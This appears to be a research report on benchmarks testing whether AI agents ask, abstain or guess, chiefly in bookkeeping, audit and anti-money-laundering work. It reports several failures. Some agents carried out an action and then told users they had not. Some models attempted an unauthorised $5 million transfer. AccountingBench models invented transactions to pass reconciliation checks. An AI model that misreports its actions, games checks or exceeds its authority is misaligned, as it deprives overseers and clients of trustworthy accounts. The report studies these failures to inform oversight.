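The AgentAbstain benchmark (July 2026) tests whether agents can tell when to act and when to hold back, either by asking or by refusing. Liu and colleagues wrote 263 pairs of tasks that are identical except for one detail. The agent should act in one version but not in the other, for instance because two records disagree. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random scores at most 25 per cent.

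Each pair of cases had one version where the model should act and one where it should hold back. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of the pairs right, and the average was 45.7 per cent. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6 per cent of the cases where they should act and held back in 59.1 per cent of those where they should not. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, at 28 per cent, which is a problem for work that consists largely of comparing documents. A model that solved the version where it should act was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back in the other version.

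In 17.8 per cent of the runs where a model should have held back, it took no harmful action but did not clearly refuse or ask a question, so the user would not have known that anything was wrong. In another 2.6 per cent, it carried out the action and then told the user that it had not, or that it could not.

### Results on the newest models

These figures go out of date quickly. On the full HiL-Bench leaderboard, GPT-5.5 solved 32 per cent of the software tasks when it had to decide whether to ask, up from 1 per cent for GPT-5.4. It solved 27 per cent of the database tasks, up from 17. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 15 per cent of the software tasks and 39 per cent of the database tasks. Progress in software is clear, but no model on the list solved even a third of all the tasks.

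For more recent models, the best evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra in October 2026. A user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and there are two reservations in that name. The researchers varied what the agent's search returned:

| What the search returns | 36 earlier agents: cancelled | Three newest models: cancelled |
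|---|---|---|
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One reservation and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One reservation, with nothing to suggest a second | 79% | 93–100% |

The percentages cover 16 tasks of this kind. When the search showed a count of two, the newest models always looked up the second record and then never acted. This is a large improvement, but it depends on a sign that something is wrong, and the search in the last row gives none. If an accounting system's supplier search returns only the first of two suppliers called Mercury, even a very careful agent will probably pay that one.

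Agents can also guess instead of asking in a longer exchange. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the lookup returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong person's account in about a quarter of conversations.

### When a question is worth its cost

Pu and colleagues put the rule for asking in words: an agent should ask when the expected value of the answer exceeds the cost of the interruption. In its simplest form, let p be the chance that the default reading is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of interrupting someone. Guessing costs (1 − p) × L on average and asking costs c, so the agent should ask when

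(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that a bill belongs to December. A wrong guess would cost $5,000, and a question would take up $40 of the project manager's time. Guessing would cost 0.1 × $5,000 = $500 on average, more than twelve times as much as asking. The agent should guess only if it is more than 99.2 per cent sure (1 − 40 ÷ 5,000). If a wrong guess would cost only $300, guessing would cost $30 on average, which is less than the cost of asking, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

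L has to include every item the choice affects. If a treatment could be wrong by $20 on one invoice, the expected cost is 0.1 × $20 = $2, which does not justify a question. If the agent will apply the same treatment to 400 invoices, the expected cost is 0.1 × $8,000 = $800, and one question settles the treatment for all of them.

The rule assumes that the person asked knows the answer and gives it in time. If the project manager could answer only half of these questions, asking would save $250 on average instead of $500, and would still be worthwhile. If the reply takes two days and the accounts are due tomorrow, c is much higher than $40.

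Flagging an assumption lowers L, the cost of a wrong guess. If a reviewer will see the flag and can correct the entry for $200, a guess with a 10% chance of being wrong has an expected cost of 0.1 × $200 = $20, which is less than the cost of asking. This saving depends on the agent raising the flag. When Zhao and colleagues told 13 earlier agents that an action could be undone, the agents that had held back before acted more often. Of the 12 that acted despite a count of two records, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs.

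Agents seem to be poor judges of both how likely they are to be wrong and how much a mistake would cost. If a wrong guess would lose the company $5,000, an agent that is 99.5 per cent sure puts the expected loss at $25 and does not ask. If it is actually right only 90 per cent of the time, the company loses $500 on average. Liu and colleagues found that models correctly held back in 58.5 per cent of tasks that would change something and 61.8 per cent of those that only called for a report, so higher stakes did not seem to make them more careful. Three models tried to make a $5 million bank transfer that they should have declined, and they failed only because the simulated account lacked the money.

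### Why agents guess

Agents often guess even when they can recognise that a request is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, May 2026) tested ten older models on 1,000 questions that people had typed into a search engine, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but none requested clarification on more than about 5 per cent when simply asked to answer. The recognition figure overstates what the models knew, since many of them also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain all of it.

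Agents show the same pattern of going ahead despite evidence that they should stop. Most of the earlier agents that Zhao and colleagues tested could report, when asked separately, that two records matched, yet most of those still acted on the first record in at least a quarter of runs. In the AgentAbstain tasks where the problem appeared during the work, 74 per cent of failures came after the agent had received the warning sign in a tool result. Three separate experiments make this the best-supported explanation for guessing by models released up to the middle of 2026. It fits the newest models less well, since they stopped whenever they had a count or a list of matching records. Longer reasoning may partly explain the difference. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of an older model, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high, it went from rarely opening the second record to nearly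 always doing so, and it almost stopped acting when two records matched.

Retrieved documents can make models less likely to ask. When Su and Cardie supplied encyclopedia passages along with the questions, the models answered more accurately but asked even less. They seem to have taken a relevant passage as a sign that the question had an answer. This is weak evidence about agents, because the models were old, only answered questions, and already asked so rarely that the rate could not fall much. Trinh and colleagues found the opposite in their database tasks, where Claude Opus 4.6 noticed far more gaps once it could explore the database. The results may differ because an agent that finds seven columns that could all mean "overall rating" can see the ambiguity, while one that finds a single plausible contract clause may not.

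Tests and training may also teach models to guess. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct, finished task and nothing otherwise, and nobody is there to answer questions. If a guess has probability p of being right, an agent that guesses scores p on average and an agent that stops to ask scores zero, so guessing scores higher even if p is only 0.1. If the test also deducted four points for a wrong result, a guess would score p − 4 × (1 − p), or 5p − 4, on average, and would score higher than asking only if p were above 0.8. Trinh and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks give complete instructions and the same score for a lucky guess as for a checked answer. A model trained to score well on such benchmarks gets no practice in asking.

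The arithmetic is certain, but its role in training commercial models is an inference. Su and Cardie argue that human raters prefer answers that look helpful, which teaches models to hide their doubts, but they did not test this. The AgentAbstain results offer some indirect support. Successive versions of GPT-5 and DeepSeek became better at acting and worse at holding back, although Claude and Gemini models became better at holding back.

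An experiment by Trinh and colleagues on Qwen3 32B, an open model, provides the most direct evidence that training matters. During training, the model gained 0.3 points for each question that hit a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task it gained up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, three good questions and one bad one would earn 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.55 points, while asking no questions would earn nothing. Even without the final bonus, asking a question raised the model's expected score if the chance of hitting a gap was better than one in four.

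After training on 120 tasks, the model asked about more of the gaps, wasted fewer questions and solved more of the 30 tasks the researchers had held back. Training only on database tasks also improved its performance on software tasks, and training only on software tasks improved its performance on database tasks, so the model had probably learned something general about when to ask. Trinh and colleagues show the gains in a chart but don't state the figures. Every task had gaps, so the results don't show how often the trained model would interrupt someone whose instructions were complete.

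The timing of a gap is a weaker explanation for guessing. Trinh and colleagues argue that agents that meet a gap midway through a task are drawn towards a plausible but wrong solution because they have already built on their first reading. But Liu and colleagues found no sign that gaps were harder to handle when they appeared midway. The kind of gap predicted difficulty better. Agents coped best with missing tools, and worst with contradictions and missing information. Wording may matter too. Pu and colleagues noticed that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong assumption, while deleting the phrase could make the gap easier to spot.

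Finally, there is often nobody to answer an agent's questions. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same incomplete tasks with different descriptions of the user. Over 300 runs, it asked 266 questions when the instructions described someone beside it, waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive who should not be disturbed. Having the user available raised its score by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. Only the description changed, so it must have caused the difference, though the study tested only one model on one set of tasks. An agent that closes the books overnight is in a situation much like the one with the busy executive, or worse, because a question would delay the work until morning.

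### People guess too, and questions cost time

The benchmarks compare agents that have incomplete instructions with agents that have complete ones, not with people. A junior accountant might well guess the delivery date too. People routinely fill gaps without asking, and conversation would hardly be possible if they didn't. Zhao and colleagues quote the philosopher David Lewis, who observed in 1979 that listeners supply an assumption that a speaker has left out, "provided that nobody objects".

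People also leave out a lot when they give instructions. Wen and colleagues collected questions that three junior researchers had asked a research agent and then rewritten because the answers disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that was missing from the first. The junior researchers could presumably have supplied some of it at the start if the agent had asked, but they may have worked out the rest only by reading a poor answer, in which case asking earlier would not have helped.

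Pu and colleagues judged that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38 per cent of the runs in which it asked any. If each unnecessary question costs $40, 50 of them per monthly close would cost a company $24,000 a year, and the accountant who answers them may start answering without much thought.

Telling an agent to be careful is also not enough. Zhao and colleagues added a line to the instructions that limited agents to what the user's words authorised. When the search showed one reservation but gave a count of two, earlier agents cancelled in 9 per cent of runs, down from 54 per cent without the line. But most of them also cancelled much less often when there was only one reservation and no need to ask. When the search returned one record with no hint of another, the extra line did not help them tell safe requests from dangerous ones.

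## How do agents perform on accounting, audit and compliance tasks?

Besides resolving ambiguities without flagging them, an agent can make plain errors, where the documents make the right treatment clear but the agent uses a different one. For example, it might copy an amount from the wrong invoice. More capable models make fewer plain errors.

Most tests of accounting work measure plain error, because they need an answer key and their designers usually choose questions with one right answer. On the hardest such test of 2026, the best model met a little over half of the marking criteria and rarely got a whole task right. The evidence on silent resolution is thinner and comes mainly from one benchmark with contradictory documents.

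### Documents that contradict each other

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on bundles of paperwork from invented businesses, each covering a month, a quarter or a year. The bundles held records such as invoices, bank statements and contracts, along with some irrelevant documents. The models had to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each entry and draw up the closing balance sheet. In 480 of the 710 bundles, the documents agreed with each other. The researchers planted a contradiction in each of the other 230, with ten bundles for each of 23 kinds of contradiction.

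In one bundle, an invoice charged no sales tax even though the customer's tax exemption certificate had expired and another document gave California's rate as 8.25 per cent. The correct response was to report the contradiction, name its kind and leave the entries and balance sheet blank. A certified accountant checked one bundle of each of the 23 kinds and confirmed that every one contained a real contradiction.

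The six models made 1,380 attempts at the contradictory bundles. They flagged that something was wrong in 1,110 of them (80 per cent) and named the contradiction correctly in 994 (72 per cent). In the remaining 270 attempts, they raised no valid flag. A reader of the resulting accounts would see the conflict resolved without comment, though the test doesn't show whether the model missed the conflict or noticed it and didn't report it.

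The kind of contradiction mattered a great deal. Each row in this table covers 60 attempts:

| Planted contradiction | Flagged and correctly named |
|---|---|
| A bank statement's closing balance conflicts with its own transactions | 98% |
| One bank shows a different amount leaving than the other shows arriving | 97% |
| A tax exemption certificate is invalid or has expired | 82% |
| Two incompatible transactions share a reference number | 68% |
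| An invoice's subtotal, tax and total do not add up | 60% |
| An invoice applies the wrong jurisdiction's tax rules | 37% |
| The company records revenue out of step with its delivery schedule | 28% |
| The company reclaims tax that the supplier's documents do not support | 23% |

The models did badly on the revenue row, which is the closest to the December bill in the earlier example. They did best when two bank figures disagreed. These counts cover only the contradictory bundles, so they do not show how often a model raises a false alarm about clean ones.

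Tumpati and colleagues scored the balance sheets for the 480 clean bundles twice. They first marked the balance sheet the model reported, then the one produced by running the model's own entries through a ledger program they had written for the benchmark.

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Balance sheet from its own entries correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% |
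| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% |

DeepSeek Chat wrote entries that would have produced the right balance sheet for almost half of the bundles, but it added them up wrongly in most of those cases. Accounting software does the adding in a real company, so the right-hand column is the fairer measure. Even by that measure, the best model failed on 45 per cent of the unambiguous bundles. None of the six models got more than 8 per cent of the foreign-currency bundles right.

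Citations were less accurate than amounts. In a smaller set of 143 bundles, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52 per cent of the entries it posted to the right accounts with the right amount. Firmer instructions about citing lowered that rate by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26 points. An auditor who followed those citations would often find that the cited document did not support the entry, even though the entry was correct.

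These models are older or cheaper than the best available in late 2026, and in the main test they answered in one pass without tools. The results therefore show what a model can do with documents it is given, but an agent also has to find those documents.

### A check that made models flag less

Since many models added up their own entries wrongly, Tumpati and colleagues tried telling them so. The experiment went like this:

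1. The model submits its journal entries and its balance sheet.
2. Software posts the entries to a ledger and calculates the balance sheet that they imply.
3. If the two differ, the software tells the model by how much. For example, the model may have reported current assets of $48,500 when its own entries give $51,300. The message does not reveal the right answer or which entry is wrong.
4. The model gets one chance to revise its answer.

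The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for the three models in the experiment. But correct flagging of contradictory documents fell by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

This second result is based on only 23 contradictory bundles, one of each kind, so falls of 13, 17 and 52 points amount to three, four and twelve bundles. The three-bundle fall was not statistically significant. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell by five bundles after two rounds of feedback, which was significant, but the plausible range for that fall was 5 to 40 points. Scores probably do fall, at least for weaker models, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

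Tumpati and colleagues think the message pushes a model towards making the figures agree. A model that has missed a contradiction receives a list of differences to fix, with no prompt to check whether the documents themselves conflict. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that missed a contradiction had no correct flag to lose. The lost flags must come from bundles that the model flagged correctly in the ordinary run. It either withdrew the flag when it revised its answer or never raised it this time.

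A company that automates its close would very likely build a check like this, since it catches a common, simple error at almost no expense. The experiment suggests that the check can also cause a contradiction that would have been flagged to go unreported. The balance sheet then looks more reliable because it has passed a test.

### Books that balanced because the model invented transactions

An earlier, longer experiment in 2025 had a similar result. Penrose, a New York group of AI researchers, built AccountingBench using a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Models closed the books month after month, and Penrose compared their balances with a certified public accountant's.

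After the first month, the models' balances were typically within 1 per cent of the accountant's. Later they were off by more than 15 per cent, or about half a million dollars, according to Penrose's report as quoted in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). A new error of 1 per cent each month would have added up to about 12 per cent after a year, so the errors seem to have grown somewhat faster than that. The models sometimes recorded transactions before correctly interpreting the source data. They then had difficulty fixing the mistakes and eventually stopped attempting corrections.

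But the models kept passing the reconciliation checks. Penrose explained, in a passage quoted in a discussion thread on frontpage, that a model can cheat the check by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones". The researchers had explicitly told the models not to do this. Accountants call an entry like this a plug, and one commenter in the thread said human bookkeepers use them all the time.

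A plug, an invented entry that makes the accounts balance, is worse than an ordinary choice the agent makes without flagging it. An agent that posts the December bill to December has at least chosen a treatment that could be correct. If the ledger and the bank differ by $4,000 and nobody knows why, a person should investigate, but an agent that invents a $4,000 expense hides the difference, so the reviewer sees nothing to explain.

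AccountingBench is out of date as a measure of accuracy, because models have improved enormously since mid-2025. The tendency to produce figures that agree may have persisted, since Tumpati and colleagues found signs of it in different models a year later. Neither test included the models that companies would choose at the end of 2026.

### Month-end tasks with one right answer

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026) is the most demanding test of agents in bookkeeping. It sets 160 tasks in ten invented companies, each at the end of a month. The AI data company Mercor built the test with Ramp, which sells finance software. Forty-two accounting experts wrote the tasks and an average of 13.7 marking criteria for each. The agent could read files, run code and use accounting software, and it had to find the seven or eight files that a typical task required.

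Nine models tried every task eight times. The four best did as follows:

| Model | Criteria met | Whole task right in a single attempt | Right at least once in eight | Right all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |

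The best result in the last column amounts to about four tasks. On 93 of the 160 tasks, no model got everything right in any attempt. But Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that at least one model earned some credit on more than 95 per cent of tasks. An accountant who receives partly correct work must check all of it to find the wrong figures.

The low scores partly reflect how the tasks were selected. The experts had written 599 candidate tasks, but leading models scored too well on them to be told apart, so Benchek and colleagues kept the ten companies whose hardest tasks gave three of those models the lowest scores. An agent would presumably score higher than 56 per cent on a typical day's bookkeeping. Independent human experts solved 20 of the selected tasks from scratch with the same files, and their answers matched the key on 273 of 276 criteria.

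Benchek and colleagues classified the errors in 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models. Faulty reasoning was the main cause in 59 to 79 per cent of the attempts, depending on the model, and none involved a misused tool. The agent had often found the right documents, and sometimes calculated the right intermediate figure, before it substituted something else.

Claude Fable 5 made one such mistake with $15,000 from a donation, which the organisation could release only with the donor's written authorisation. The agent treated a programme director's report as that authorisation and released the money. This is a plain error, since no reasonable reader would take a staff member's report for the donor's consent. But the ledger would look the same if the authorisation had been unclear and an agent had settled the question without flagging it. Releasing a restricted balance moves it from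 one category to another, so the organisation's total funds stay the same and every total still agrees.

Another failure comes from a public practice task in which Muse Spark 1.1 had to check whether a law firm had correctly classified the costs of outside attorneys. The firm had paid $23,500 to outside attorneys for work on one client's case and recorded it as an expense. It should have recorded the fees as an advance on the client's behalf, which is an asset. The agent found the bills but did not open the addendum that authorised the firm to recover them. Because the fees were missing from both the ledger of client advances and the matching account, both showed zero, and the agent concluded that they reconciled and that the accounts needed no correction.

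The agent did include a caveat, making its conclusion subject to a review of records for two other cases, which the firm kept outside the system. A reviewer who followed up on that caveat would have looked in the wrong place. The agent's mistake was again a plain error, because the files contained everything it needed.

APEX-Accounting does not measure whether agents ask for clarification when they need it. Before choosing the hardest companies, Benchek and colleagues removed 24 tasks in which the agent should have refused or asked for clarification, because there were few of them and they would have needed a person to reply. They also checked that each remaining task had a single defensible answer. They acknowledge that accountants must constantly decide whether to ask or to proceed on an assumption. An agent could score 100 per cent and still guess whenever a fact, such as a delivery date,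 is missing. Testing for this would require an accounting version of HiL-Bench, with facts removed and somebody available to supply them.

Some scores depended heavily on the budget per task. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8 per cent of the criteria with a budget of $1 and 55.2 per cent with a budget of $50, when its average cost was $32.36. Muse Spark 1.1 gained less than 5 points over the same range and cost $5.25 per attempt at the top budget. A company that caps spending on an expensive model could get much worse bookkeeping than the published score suggests.

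Changing the harness, by contrast, raised the average score by only 1.2 points. Huang and colleagues found that the harness had a larger effect than the model on how often agents ask questions. Although the two studies used different harnesses and tasks, together they suggest that buyers could choose a harness that makes little difference to accuracy on complete tasks but makes an agent much less likely to ask about incomplete ones.

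### Money-laundering alerts

A compliance analyst's mistakes are harder to detect than a bookkeeper's. A bookkeeping error can show up as totals that don't match, but a bank that wrongly closes an alert may never learn that the customer was laundering money.

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, tested language models on deciding whether to dismiss an alert, keep monitoring the customer or escalate the case. They used synthetic data, mainly 20,000 alerts from a generator fitted to the confidential records of a real bank. From their precision and recall figures one can work out roughly what would happen to every 100 alerts that deserved escalation:

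| Method | Escalated correctly | Missed | Other alerts escalated by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 78 | 22 | 355 |
| Language model alone | 60 | 40 | 134 |
| Machine learning on the network of payments | 71 | 29 | 83 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence and checks | 75 | 25 | 67 |

The language model alone missed more suspicious alerts than any other method in the table. It improved once the system gave it the bank's policies and the customer's records and required it to cite them. The system also changed a key fact in each case to see whether the decision changed. With these measures, the rate of invented policy claims fell from 14 to 2 per cent.

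The required answer format is more relevant to silent resolution. The model had to list the evidence against its decision and any missing evidence, which gives a reviewer a fixed place to look for doubts. Torres and colleagues describe a test of whether the model would express uncertainty when given conflicting and incomplete evidence, but they report no result. Their figures therefore show that the system made fewer plain errors, but not whether it flagged the cases it could not settle.

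### Tracing stolen money

Cryptocurrency transaction records are public, so agents can be tested on real cases. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, November 2026) tested an agent on tracing the money from 24 thefts and other incidents from 2018 to 2025. The agent ran on GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than any in the accounting benchmarks above. It started from a few known transfers, chose for itself which accounts to follow, and submitted a list of the transfers it identified as relevant.

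Precision here is the share of submitted transfers that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant transfers that the agent submitted. "Seen" is the share of relevant transfers that appeared in the agent's search results, whether or not it submitted them.

| Case | Relevant transfers | Submitted | Precision | Recall | Seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Finance | 45 | 45 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 100% |
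| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 712 | 100% | 65.3% | 100% |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 6 | 16.7% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Bitpoint | 52 | 648 | 7.6% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 2,085 | 94.2% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Average of all 24 cases | – | – | 80.8% | 59.7% | 84.7% |

The agent did well on many small and medium-sized cases. On the three largest, the transfers it submitted were mostly correct, but it found fewer than 2 per cent of the relevant ones. It was limited to 50 rounds of searching, and it stopped with nearly all of the trail unexplored. On BadgerDAO, the agent had all 189 relevant transfers in its search results but submitted only the one it had been given as a starting clue. Fu and colleagues ran each case only once, so some of these results may be due to chance.

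The Vulcan Forged case comes closest to an agent resolving an ambiguity without flagging it. The agent saw all 1,090 relevant transfers but left out 378. It excluded some of these because the stolen money had been mixed with other funds in intermediate accounts, and the agent could not confirm that the money coming out was the stolen part. An investigator might reasonably include or exclude such transfers, but would want to know they existed. The agent was required to submit a list of transfers and a reason for stopping, but not a list of what it had excluded and why.

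Leaving transfers out can also be a sensible default. In another case, Lendf.Me, the agent left out 193 relevant transfers it had seen, but 192 of them were for an amount of zero. Fu and colleagues recommend that agents record their exclusions so an investigator can tell a deliberate decision from an oversight.

Spot checks would not reveal these omissions. Fu and colleagues compared GPT-6 Astra with three older GPT-5.6 models on the Bybit case. Between 87 and 95 per cent of the transfers that each model submitted were correct, so a supervisor who sampled the submissions would have rated all four about equally. But GPT-6 Astra had kept 52 per cent of the relevant transfers it saw, while each of the others had kept less than 5 per cent.

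Tracing stolen cryptocurrency differs from handling a bank's alerts, which involves customer records, the customer's explanations and a decision about the account. The results are most useful as a warning about what accuracy figures don't measure.

### Customer checks and audit procedures

Banks also compare their customers' names with official sanctions lists, and almost every match turns out to be a different person. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested whether freely available models could sort these matches, using public lists and invented customers, some with Turkish names. The researchers registered their plan in advance, then discovered an error in how they had built the test. Correcting it reversed their conclusion about safety, and they published both results. A bank that tests an agent privately on its own data could easily make a similar mistake and never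 find it.

Another common check is to search the news for reports that a customer has been involved in crime. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) describes an agent that gives each customer a risk score and a written justification. Its designers argue that the justification lets a reviewer find errors quickly and decide whether to escalate. This is plausible, but a persuasive justification can still omit the most important assumption, such as that the Maria Lopez in a newspaper article is the Maria Lopez who opened the account.

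There is less evidence on audit procedures. *AuditBench* combined real financial tables with synthetic transactions and tested whether models could find errors and match them to the accounting standards they break. This is a useful part of an audit, but the models start with prepared data and do not have to decide what evidence to collect. In *Testing Gen AI platforms*, Pierpoint (2025) tried three general chatbots on audit work for ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, in September 2025. Pierpoint began with the view that the case for using such tools to identify risks of serious misstatement, or to calculate materiality, "has not been made". This small test of chatbots is more than a year old and can't settle how well a current agent would do. Neither source shows how often an agent carrying out a full audit procedure would make a choice without flagging it.

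### Where the results favour AI

AI does much better on narrow, repetitive work, most clearly on transaction classification, which means assigning each payment to the right account. In 2025 Digits, which sells AI bookkeeping, tested 19 models on 17,792 real transactions, and no general model reached 70 per cent accuracy, according to Public Accountant. *Beyond the AI Hype* (Hapke, Pu and colleagues, 2026) put the ceiling at 73 per cent in January. In a later Digits test, *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, the best general models did better than outsourced accountants on 2,000 transactions from four businesses. A panel of professional accountants provided the answers against which both were judged.

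Digits has an interest in persuading companies that AI can do their books, so its headline deserves some caution, but the improvement is believable because it fits the general progress of models. A broader test gave lower scores than the best specialised systems might suggest. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reported that the best of 19 models scored 77.3 per cent on 101 workflows set by DualEntry, another software vendor.

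Even classification can be ambiguous. A payment to Uber may be a travel expense or part of the cost of serving a customer, and the account that paid for it can be the only clue. Without that clue, the model has to guess, and its answer is scored only as right or wrong. A score of 80 per cent could therefore include some lucky guesses, and some of the errors could be guesses that the model didn't flag.

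The best evidence that AI improves accounting comes from people who use it in their jobs. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2026) combined a survey of 277 accountants with data from firms that use AI bookkeeping tools. According to Benchek and colleagues, the survey found that AI had improved the quality of the accountants' work, though many worried about data security and their jobs. Public Accountant reported that accountants who used the software finished the monthly close 7.5 days sooner on average. They moved 8.5 per cent of their time, about three and a half hours in a 40-hour week, from data entry to quality checks and talking to clients. Their ledgers were 12 per cent more detailed, and quality did not fall.

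These are large practical benefits that no benchmark can show. If the firms chose whether to adopt the software, better-run firms may have adopted it first, which could explain some of the difference. The accountants also remained in charge of the work, so the results support using AI with a person in the loop but don't show what would happen without one.

The accountants' gains depended on their experience. Senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Junior staff gained less and were more likely to accept the software's output, even when it had marked the result as uncertain. If a junior accepts everything, flagging an assumption does not keep it out of the accounts. The school also presents Choi and Xie's findings as early evidence that AI errors can pass through human review.

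## Why can human review not keep pace?

Suppose an agent at a mid-sized company produces 1,200 items a day, such as journal entries and matched invoices, and a person needs three minutes to review each one. That makes 3,600 minutes, or 60 hours, of checking for every day of output. The company would need 7.5 full-time reviewers who did nothing else for eight hours a day. If it has only two, they have 960 minutes between them, and the company has three options:

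| Option | Items reviewed per day | Time per item | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review carefully and let the queue grow | 320 | 3 minutes | 880 more items waiting every evening |
| Review everything, but faster | 1,200 | 48 seconds | Barely time to open the invoice behind an entry |
| Review carefully, but only some items | 320 | 3 minutes | Nobody looks at 73 per cent of the work |

After 20 working days, the queue in the first row would hold 17,600 items. Even if the agent stopped, the two reviewers would need another 55 working days to clear it. A company with a month-end deadline can't wait that long, so it reviews items faster or reviews fewer of them, perhaps without ever deciding to. *The most underrated AI investment*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Business Today, describes a hypothetical team whose load grows from 50 decisions a day to 500, and warns that "review can quietly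 become approval".

Surveys suggest that finance staff already spend a lot of time checking AI output. IT-Online's *As AI expands, finance leaders demand transparency* (2026) reports on a white paper for the accounting software company Sage, which surveyed more than 2,000 senior finance decision-makers. Finance staff spent nearly 13 hours a week reconstructing, validating and defending AI output, and 19 per cent spent 30 hours or more. Datarails, which also sells finance software, surveyed 270 finance chiefs and got 26 per cent of the working week, or about 10 hours, according to ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop*. Both figures are estimates from companies with an interest in presenting checking as a problem that better software can solve. In a brief for Sage, IDC found that oversight absorbs about a quarter of the productivity that AI adds, so the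 gains still seem to outweigh the time spent checking.

Reviewers can also be the most expensive part of running an agent. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by a manager at the database company MongoDB, cites McKinsey's figures for a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the agent's variable running costs, and model usage 20 to 25 per cent. A bank that wants to reduce these costs will therefore consider cutting human review first.

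Companies may not be able to hire enough qualified reviewers. IDC's *Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026) describes a lasting shortage of qualified people in finance and compliance, and predicts that keeping a human in the loop will become unworkable within two to three years. The reason is that a company can double an agent's output much faster than it can train an accountant.

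### How finance teams review now

In an IDC survey reported by the Cyprus Mail, 70 to 74 per cent of finance and accounting staff, depending on the task, either check only the exceptions or keep a person involved in most decisions. Because the figure combines these two arrangements, it doesn't show how much of the work anyone looks at. If the agent in the example flags 3 per cent of its items as exceptions, a person checks 36 a day, which takes under two hours. Keeping a person involved in most decisions means checking more than 600 items a day, which takes more than 30 hours.

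Forty-five per cent of finance professionals surveyed by Medius, which sells software for paying invoices, said their team often acts on AI recommendations without human intervention (*AI and Trust*, 2026).

IDC warned that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security when people have to assess large volumes of machine decisions. One risk it named is cognitive overload, where tired reviewers delay decisions and miss warnings because there is too much to take in. The other is vigilance atrophy, where staff become less alert after a system has run smoothly for a long time and approve its decisions without proper scrutiny. More reviewers would help with overload but would do little about vigilance atrophy.

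### What a sample can find

A company that can't review everything can review a random sample. Let p be the share of items that are wrong, and d the share of errors that a reviewer spots when looking straight at them. The chance that a sample of n items turns up at least one error is

1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance, n has to be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln (1 − p × d), which gives these sample sizes:

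| Items that are wrong | Errors the reviewer spots | Sample needed | Time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 1% | 70% | 427 | 21 hours |
| 1% | 10% | 2,995 | 150 hours |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 | 150 hours |
| 0.1% | 70% | 4,279 | 214 hours |

The formula assumes a very large number of items. If a single day's 1,200 items include 12 errors, a reviewer who never misses an error in the items they check would need a sample of about 265.

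If 1 per cent of a day's 1,200 items are wrong, two reviewers who together check 320 items will have about three of the 12 errors in their sample. If they spot 70 per cent of the errors in the sample, they can expect to find at least one on most days, but they will correct only about two a day. Over 20 working days, about 195 of the 240 errors will stay in the ledger.

Sampling works better when an agent keeps making the same mistake. If it misreads a policy and so treats 5 per cent of items wrongly, a sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the errors. A reviewer who recognises the mistake can then search for the others.

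Reviewing only the exceptions an agent flags can't replace a random sample, because it doesn't show how many of the unflagged items are wrong.

### Why silent resolutions are harder to catch

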